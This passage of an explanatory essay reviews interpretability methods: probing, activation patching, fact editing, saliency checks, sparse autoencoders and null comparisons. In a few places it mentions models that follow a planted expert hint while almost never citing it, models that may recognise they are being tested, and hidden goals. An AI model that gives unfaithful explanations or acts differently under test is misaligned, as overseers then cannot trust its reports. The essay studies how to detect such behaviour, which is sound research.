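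A researcher can rerun the same prompt through a network with one activation changed, whereas nobody in medicine can both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues still treat it as an open question when this method, activation patching, gives a true counterfactual, because a counterfactual requires a decision about what stays fixed. In the Mary circuit, for example, the effect of removing the name mover heads depends on whether the researcher lets the backup heads react or holds them at their original values.

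In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. This figure reflects wording more than error, because they classified claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely.

### Removing what a probe can find

The most direct way to test whether a model uses some information is to delete it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, and removed the direction it relied on. For a single direction w of length one, that means replacing the activations h by

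$$h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed the directions it used too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

Deleting anything from a network may damage it, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict, which it normally got right 94% of the time.

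| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
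| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deleting them (0.085). Six properties are too few to prove that no relation exists, but the phrase-start result refutes the assumption that a model uses whatever a probe can decode.

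The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is fairly good. After Elazar and colleagues deleted this information, they could restore accuracy fully by giving back the 12-type labels and retraining the output step. When they hid the word to be predicted, the deletion reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. Deleting them left BERT hardly able to predict anything, but so did deleting 738 random directions from the 768 activations it has per word at each layer.

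A harmless deletion doesn't prove that the model never uses the information. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, and they seemed to matter in the middle layers when words were hidden. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, so BERT had evidently reconstructed most of it. They warn that what they remove only approximates the property, and they advise caution in interpreting the results causally.

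### Editing a board the model never saw

Replacing information is a stricter test than deleting it, because the researcher can predict the new output exactly. The board game Othello suits this test well. Two players place black and white discs, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "C5", with no board or rules. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all games, from the training data.

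A probe consisting of a small neural network could recover the board from the activations with an error of 1.7% per square, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues chose one disc, flipped its colour to get a new board B′, and adjusted the activations x by gradient descent until the probe p reported B′:

$$x \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p(x),B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

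where the loss L measures how far the probe's report is from B′ and α is the step size. They had to repeat this in every layer from the middle of the network onwards, because the next layer would otherwise partly restore the original disc.

If the new board had N legal moves, they took the model's N highest-scoring moves and counted as errors any that were wrong or missing. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On 1,000 other boards, which no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. They also used the edits to make saliency maps of the board, which show how much each disc matters for a predicted move. These maps score discs that the model represents internally, although its input is a list of moves.

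Li and colleagues had found that linear probes did badly, and concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes did badly because they used the labels natural to a person, black and white, instead of the model's. Linear probes for black and white discs were right about 75% of the time, but probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99.6%. Adding one of these directions to the activations flipped a disc as effectively as the earlier edits by gradient descent, with 0.10 errors against 2.72 for no edit. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later used an unsupervised method to find the board in seven language models trained on the game, with up to 99% accuracy.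 That is further evidence that such models represent the board, but the edits by Nanda and colleagues are better evidence that a model uses it.

Even here, the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the model often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it completed the board. Late in the game most squares are full and any empty one is likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board in the second half of the game still changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The model apparently has more than one way to choose a move, and an edit can succeed even if the board accounts for only part of how the model chooses.

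### Where a fact is and where to change it

If an intervention locates where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) relied on this idea to develop ROME, a method for rewriting single facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights and 28 layers.

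They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the normal run into the noisy one, a few adjacent layers at a time, and measures how much of the probability comes back:

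$$p(\text{Seattle}\mid \text{noise},\,\text{restored activations})-p(\text{Seattle}\mid \text{noise})$$

Layers with a large tracing effect presumably carry the fact. ROME then changes the weights of one neuron layer to make the model give a new, false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. In GPT-J, ROME usually edits layer 6, because tracing effects are large in early layers on average.

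For individual facts, the tracing effect did not usefully predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of which layer to edit accounted by itself for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. It achieved 99% of the possible gain at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so at most layers there was little variation left to explain. But they got similar results with three other editing methods and with stricter measures, such as whether the model still gave the new answer when the question was paraphrased. They also tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Tracing helped most, explaining an additional 3% of the variation, in an artificial task that copied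 the tracing set-up, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

They still think tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, but they distinguish this from where a change would have most effect. An edit in one layer can apparently override what several other layers contribute. But this defence of tracing weakens the claims of many researchers who had offered successful edits as proof that they had found the right location. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success is poor evidence about any particular location.

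### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found one way in which an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. They studied patching along a single direction v, which changes only part of a layer's activations. If a is the activations in the source run and b those in the run being changed, the result is

$$b+\big(v\cdot a-v\cdot b\big)\,v$$

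Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit normally contributes to the output. The first holds x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, meaning it is zero on every input. Suppose we run the network on 3 and patch from a run on 7, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2·2 + 3 = 7. This is the output we would expect if the direction carried x, although the third unit still holds 3. The output changed because the difference between the two runs in the disconnected unit made the dormant unit nonzero.

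Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. For the Mary sentence, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the name to avoid came first or second, and the name movers respond to this signal. A neuron layer sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues searched that layer for a direction that would reverse the signal when patched, using distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent. They measured the percentage by which patching reduced the difference in score between the two names. At 100%, the model scores the names equally on average, and above that it scores the wrong name higher.

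| What they patched | Neuron layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 124% |
| The direction they found | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Patching one direction in the neuron layer removed almost half the difference, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. At least three quarters of the dimensions in such a layer have no effect on its output, so there are many disconnected directions. The patch also made the layer produce a strong signal of a kind it didn't produce on ordinary sentences. The direction in the residual stream, where the name movers get their information, still worked without its disconnected part, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as the model's real signal.

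Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped invent distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the test may reject good explanations. They attribute the practical cases of illusion to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method, but say the examples advanced the field.

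The reply has some force. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, can make the misleading direction the real one and turn the other two into a disconnected direction and a dormant one. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the neuron layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the neuron layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They find this implausible because nearly every neuron layer between two communicating parts would have to contain such a pair. But whether signals that cancel out count as "used" is partly a matter of definition.

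Makelov and colleagues' result may also explain why ROME works. They showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit, so an edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Does an intervention settle the matter?

The neuron-layer patch worked by giving GPT-2 activations it would not normally produce. This alone doesn't make an intervention worthless, since the edits to unreachable Othello boards did the same. But the researchers found their edits differently. Makelov and colleagues chose a direction because it changed which name GPT-2 chose, so that change was not a separate test of the direction. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations only until the probe's output matched the new board, and separately tested whether the model predicted legal moves for that board. An accidental pathway would be unlikely to pass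 that test for hundreds of boards.

Controls can also be too weak. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but the models cited the expert as their reason in less than 2% of their explanations. To test whether the computation behind the explanations still used the hint, Eftekharizadeh intervened on a direction in one model's activations that predicted the hint very accurately. This had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a similar random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the expert had named.

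Amnesic probing also compared its deletions with deletions of random directions, so part of the effect of deleting part-of-speech information could be of this kind. Restoring the labels did repair the damage, however. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the hint is "not established", because the model might use it in a way the experiment didn't test.

An effect may also be specific to the prompts in the experiment. In BERT, deleting part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 when the word was left in the input, but around layers 3 and 12 when it was masked. Joshi and colleagues cite edits that fail when someone rephrases the question, and circuits that stop accounting for a behaviour on new kinds of input. Causal abstraction has the same limit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually can't test every pair of inputs, so they sample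 some at random. Perfect agreement on the sample is evidence only about inputs like those sampled.

### What each community would accept

Researchers who work on input attribution consider a word used if changing it changes the model's output. They can test this on ordinary sentences without editing activations. If replacing one word in a harmful request turns a refusal into an answer, that is enough to show a user that the word mattered, wherever in the network it had its effect.

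Probing researchers who want to claim that a model uses information, and not just that the information is present, would probably accept an experiment like that of Elazar and colleagues, preferably with scrambled labels as a further control. Deleting the information should reduce performance more than deleting something comparable, and restoring it should bring performance back. In concept-based work, changing the concept should change the prediction, as it does when a doctor corrects a concept in a bottleneck model. Concept-based researchers also need evidence that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

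Circuit researchers set the strictest standard: a replacement must produce the specific output their account predicts, and it must do so through parts that carry the same signal when nobody intervenes. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction meets this standard, but the neuron-layer direction doesn't. The Othello board largely meets it, but it isn't a complete account of the late game.

An engineer who only wants the model to refuse new jailbreaks can reasonably ignore the circuit researchers' last condition. If an edit works reliably on prompts that nobody used to develop it, the engineer doesn't need to know whether it uses an existing pathway or opens a dormant one. The difference matters a great deal to an investigator who wants to know whether a model was already acting on certain information, such as a sign that it was being tested, because a pathway opened by the experiment is no evidence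 of what the model did before.

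## Whether the tests can tell a right explanation from a wrong one

An investigator who finds signs that a model recognised a test has to rule out the possibility that the method would find such signs in any model. A method that did so would be useless, even if it reliably detected real recognition. Researchers check for this with a null comparison, in which they run the method where there is nothing for it to find. Eftekharizadeh did this by scrambling the labels, and a direction fitted to the scrambled labels produced most of the effect of the direction fitted to the real ones. People working on saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders all came up with similar comparisons, and each time some popular method did worse than its users had assumed.

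### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum requirement for any saliency method. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back one block of layers at a time. After each step, they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

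Plain gradient saliency passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map. Guided backpropagation works like gradient saliency but sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps did not change, however many layers the researchers randomised.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps after several blocks had lost their weights, and a linear model shows why. Against a black baseline, the method multiplies each weight by the brightness of its pixel. Take four pixels, one set of learned weights and one set of random weights:

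| Brightness | Learned weight | Contribution | Random weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | −1 | −8 |

A map that shows only the size of each contribution highlights the two bright pixels in both cases, because the image has content only there. The difference is visible only in the signs of the contributions. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the model's top layers.

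In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on them. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. Gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst relying only on visual inspection could conceivably mistake a memorising network's integrated gradients for legitimate ones. They also ran an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

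*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the images. Its tests used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks trained to name one or the other. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of an untrained network. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect the model when the picture contains more than one object. On a photograph of a single bird, it highlights the bird regardless of what the network has learned, so a user can't tell from the map whether the network learned anything.

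Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is right. A program that coloured pixels according to a checksum of the model's weights would explain nothing, but it would pass because its picture would change after even the slightest randomisation.

### Probes and meaningless labels

By 2018, language researchers were already comparing probes on trained and untrained networks, and they sometimes found little difference. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy, while a probe on an untrained network given the same word vectors reached 96.3%. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) added a comparison that randomises the labels and leaves the network unchanged.

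The control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. "Love" might always have tag 17 and "river" tag 3. ELMo's activations can help a probe recognise the word, but nothing ELMo learned about grammar predicts the tag, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

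| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe could memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. In another task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends. The control version used a random rule for each word, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with 1,000 hidden neurons did slightly better on these random rules (93.0%) than on English grammar (92.3%).

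Selectivity also showed a difference between the trained and untrained networks that accuracy had not. With a linear probe, it was 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. The larger probes also often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes had themselves combined two clues, that the word is a name and that it ends in "s".

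Adebayo and colleagues took the idea for their second test from a 2017 paper in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks can memorise random labels. Hewitt and Liang discuss the same paper, but only to contrast it with their control task, in which a word keeps its random tag wherever it appears. They don't cite Adebayo and colleagues' saliency paper from the year before.

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controlled baselines but thought the control task was a poor choice. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same label every time. The ideal model for the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words, which isn't much like a model of any language. Voita and Titov objected that finding a selective probe meant trying many sizes and settings, whereas their description-length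 measure gave sensible results with the settings that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to turn a language model into its own probe. This probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The researchers attributed the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for learning the tags, because they are random.

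These replies cast doubt on using selectivity to rank probes, but they don't justify using plain accuracy instead. Current work seems to take the sensible approach of designing the control around the most likely shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

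### Readable features in an untrained model

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders often judge them by automatic interpretability scores. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and describes the feature. A model then receives further examples with certain words marked and must use the description to tell which markings are correct. If it can, the feature gets a high score.

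Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed such scores for Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several randomized versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original table of weights. Another was the model before training. As a stricter control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that a repeated word gave the model a different input each time.

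For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control's scores were close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models.

An untrained network can contain readable features because a random calculation leaves a good deal of its input intact. Suppose that a token's activations are x = Dz, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries and D holds one direction for each entry. Multiplying by a random table of weights W gives

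$$Wx=(WD)\,z$$

An autoencoder can still recover the list z, because only the directions have changed. Real layers aren't purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear layers preserve this structure and may even strengthen it.

The features themselves were different in kind. One from the untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether it referred to tennis coaches or to Asics shoes. One from the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about local economies. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature spreads over different tokens. If a fraction p of the feature's total activation falls on token i, its entropy is

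$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

which is 0 for a feature that is active on one token and 2 bits for one spread evenly over four. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features combined high entropy with high scores. In randomised models it stayed lower and didn't grow with depth.

The natural objection is that an untrained network still has structure worth describing. Heap and colleagues accept this, and suggest that an autoencoder may be giving a faithful account of the simple computation that a random network performs. Adebayo and colleagues had made a similar concession about images, since the architecture of an untrained network already processes pictures in a particular way. It is a good defence of the autoencoder, but it doesn't help anyone who cites the score as evidence of learning. What matters for that purpose is the ratio

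$$\frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{the model learned these features})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{the model learned nothing})}$$

and if it is close to one, a high score should leave people's beliefs about learning where they were. Someone who claims only that a layer has sparse structure needs a different null comparison, and the noise control is a reasonable one. The scores did pass that.

The result also has limits. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that such scores distinguish trained from random transformers with a single layer, and the gap in Pythia was also wider for the smallest model. A 2024 study of models that play chess found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language is a special case, because rare words usually have specific meanings, while a useful idea in chess needn't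 be rare. They claim only that the average score can't show whether autoencoders find anything beyond what is in a random model.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. A scan tests a huge number of points at once, and with the usual 5% threshold, about 50 out of every 1,000 will look active by chance. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

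In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue that every branch of interpretability has the same problem. In a minimal example, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Some activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than one would expect from an untrained network. The usual correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. Other cases are harder because the effect is large compared with chance and looks small only when compared with the effect in a randomised network.

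They therefore propose a routine test. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. When applied to probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Instead of randomising the whole model, a researcher can randomise one block of layers, use a checkpoint from early in training, or rotate a layer's activations, as Bau and colleagues did for Network Dissection in 2017. Several of these options need at most one extra run of the model, so the extra compute is a poor reason to leave them out.

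*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that most fixes for these faults so far, such as random baselines and limits on the size of probes, were statistical ones that researchers introduced one at a time. This weakens the objection, which some people would raise, that better methods will fix the faults without any statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work and studies of what users understand, but not the pragmatic approach, since a benchmark of usefulness can also have false positives. For such a benchmark, I think the right comparison is usually a simpler tool. An engineer with a working detector for harmful requests has good reason to care whether a list of keywords does as well, but little reason to care whether the detector would also work on a random network.

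The dead salmon fits only some of what goes wrong, and Méloux and colleagues separate four problems:

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A correlation disappears with a new sample | More data, repeated runs, corrections for multiple tests |
| Poor fit | Even the best linear probe predicts badly | Reporting the remaining error, allowing other kinds of explanation |
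| A claim about something else | Decodability serves as evidence of computation | Null comparisons, or a narrower claim |
| Non-uniqueness | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Richer tests, or reporting all of them |

They consider non-uniqueness the deepest of these, and no amount of extra data on the same question removes it.

### Counting the rivals

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al.) uses networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

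They ran every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to output as its own network, and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to test which neurons in the network hold its variables. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

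Numbers this large invite the suspicion that the rivals are all the same explanation in different words. Some may be, but an example from a second network of the same size shows a real conflict. Two neurons, p and q, feed its output in one of the circuits:

| Inputs | p: "the inputs are equal" | q: "the inputs are not both 1" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
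| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (Never occurs) | 0 | 0 | ? |

This circuit had 24 interpretations. In one, the output is "not p" and q has no effect. In another, the output is "q and not p", so it also depends on q. Both interpretations match every row that occurs. Others arise because someone has to choose the threshold at which an activation counts as 1 instead of 0. For example, one first-layer neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. It computes "not both" if the threshold is near zero, but "neither" if the threshold is 0.32.

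The algorithm-first test was more demanding. In the second network, the researchers tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and only four aligned perfectly. That makes the test worth running, though it did not narrow the candidates to a single explanation.

Larger networks allowed even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable, so the true numbers of circuits and interpretations are higher.

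These networks are much smaller than a language model. A somewhat larger one, which told handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but those layers were also tiny. A large model that does many things at once may allow fewer rival explanations. When the researchers trained small networks on several logical operations together, the number of rivals fell with each extra operation up to four, with no clear change after that.

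Rival explanations also occur outside such exercises. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. The Mary circuit also has a rival, the smaller circuit that scored better on faithfulness.

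### Can several explanations be right?

One response is that the standard is too weak. If "q does nothing" and "q can veto the answer" both pass, then passing isn't enough to establish either. Méloux and colleagues found that tightening the standard by preferring the simplest explanation still didn't single one out, and they ask why a quite different account should be rejected for having one more neuron. In some networks, two explanations are equally simple mirror images of each other, so no general preference gives a reason to choose one over the other. A stricter form of causal abstraction would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

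The other response is that one system can have several correct descriptions. Physicists can describe a pendulum with Lagrange's version of mechanics or Hamilton's. The two versions use different quantities but give identical predictions, and few physicists worry about which is true. On this view, an explanation has to support prediction and control, and if two explanations do so equally well, people can use whichever is more convenient.

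Each response seems right about some of the rivals. Two circuits that can each compute XOR alone don't contradict each other, but many papers mistakenly write about "the circuit" as if there were only one. The two accounts of q, however, make opposite predictions about a state with p and q both at 0. That difference doesn't matter if an explanation should cover only what happens on real inputs, in which case the accounts are two descriptions of the same thing. But circuit researchers usually want an explanation to predict the effects of interventions too, and by that standard at most one of the accounts is correct.

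Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the full set of explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out. They say that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation, but not that the behaviour has a unique location, and that a sparse autoencoder can find readable features without those being the only possible ones. A set of explanations is less satisfying to read than a single diagram, but it would tell an engineer which parts all the remaining explanations share, which are the parts to rely on.

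### Separating the rivals

One intervention is enough to distinguish the two accounts of p and q. The test runs the network on 1 and 1, where p is 1 and q is 0, then replaces p with its value from a run on 0 and 1, so that p and q are both 0. If the output stays at 0, q has a veto, and if it becomes 1, q has none. An output halfway between would count against both accounts. However, the intervention puts the network in a state that no input produces, the worry Makelov and colleagues raised about dormant pathways.

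Detecting redundant circuits takes a different experiment. Someone who claims to have found the only route can remove it from the whole network and check whether the behaviour survives, as it did when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads. Testing on new inputs also helps, if the task has any. XOR has only four inputs, so every explanation has already been tested on all of them, but the explanation of the Mary circuit could be tested on prompts that repeat both names. Dropping a test never helps, because it can only increase the number of rival explanations that pass.

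Interchange interventions need their own null comparison. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that methods based on causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks. The search for a match between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables has a lot of freedom, and with enough freedom it can make almost any algorithm fit. A researcher who reports that an algorithm aligns with a trained network should therefore run the same search, with the same freedom, on an untrained one.

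## How much of a model must be accounted for

An explanation can pass every null comparison and still cover only a tiny part of a model. Whether that matters depends on the claim. A rejected loan applicant wants an account of one decision. Most circuit research concerns one behaviour, such as choosing between two names. Researchers who want to rule out a hidden goal need something close to the whole network, because the goal could be in any part they left out. Showing that a model has an ability takes much less. For example, one well-tested mechanism is enough to show that a model can recognise when it is being tested.

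People usually argue about coverage in percentages, and researchers have to decide what to count in the numerator and denominator. Depending on those choices, the same experiment can yield a figure of 98% or 10%.

### One circuit with several scores

The 87% for the Mary circuit is a ratio. If M is the intact model and F the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, the percentage for input x is

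$$100\times\frac{F(x)_{\text{right}}-F(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{right}}-M(x)_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make before calculating such a score:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole parts or only connections between them
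- what to put in place of the original activations
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found seven different combinations.

An invented example shows why the second choice matters. Suppose a circuit diagram shows head A affecting the output only through head B. In the model, A adds 5 to the correct name's lead through B and subtracts 1 by acting on the output directly, so the lead is 4. A researcher who ablates all the other heads keeps both of A's effects and scores the circuit at 4/4, or 100%. A researcher who ablates every connection missing from the diagram removes the direct effect and gets 5/4, or 125%. The second test matches the diagram more closely, and its result shows that the diagram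 leaves something out.

Wang and colleagues described the Mary circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues varied the testing method on this circuit and two others, seemingly unimportant changes often gave significantly different scores.

The replacement activations also affect what the circuit has to do. If they are averages over sentences with the same grammar, the circuit only has to supply the names, but if they are zeros, it has to work without anything the other heads normally contribute. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit's task differs with each method, and they don't recommend one method as correct. The 87% is therefore a share of a task that the researchers partly defined when they chose how to ablate.

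### 98.2% or 10%

Researchers can score a sparse autoencoder on any text, not just on one task. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They measure this by the increase in loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. With the layer's activations set to zero, the loss is 12, about what the model would get by treating 160,000 tokens as equally likely. With the autoencoder's version, it is 2.2. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

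$$\frac{12-2.2}{12-2.0}=98\%$$

If the loss of models like this one rises by 0.2 each time their developers cut the training compute to a tenth, a model trained with 10% of the compute would have a loss of 2.2. On this scale, the same autoencoder seems to have lost most of what training achieved. The table shows other results for this invented model on both scales, along with the percentage rise in loss.

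| Loss after the replacement | Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.058 | 99.4% | 2.9% | 51% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| 2.4 | 96% | 20% | 1% |
| 2.8 | 92% | 40% | 0.01% |

The recovered share stays high because a model with a layer set to zero is so bad that nearly anything looks good beside it.

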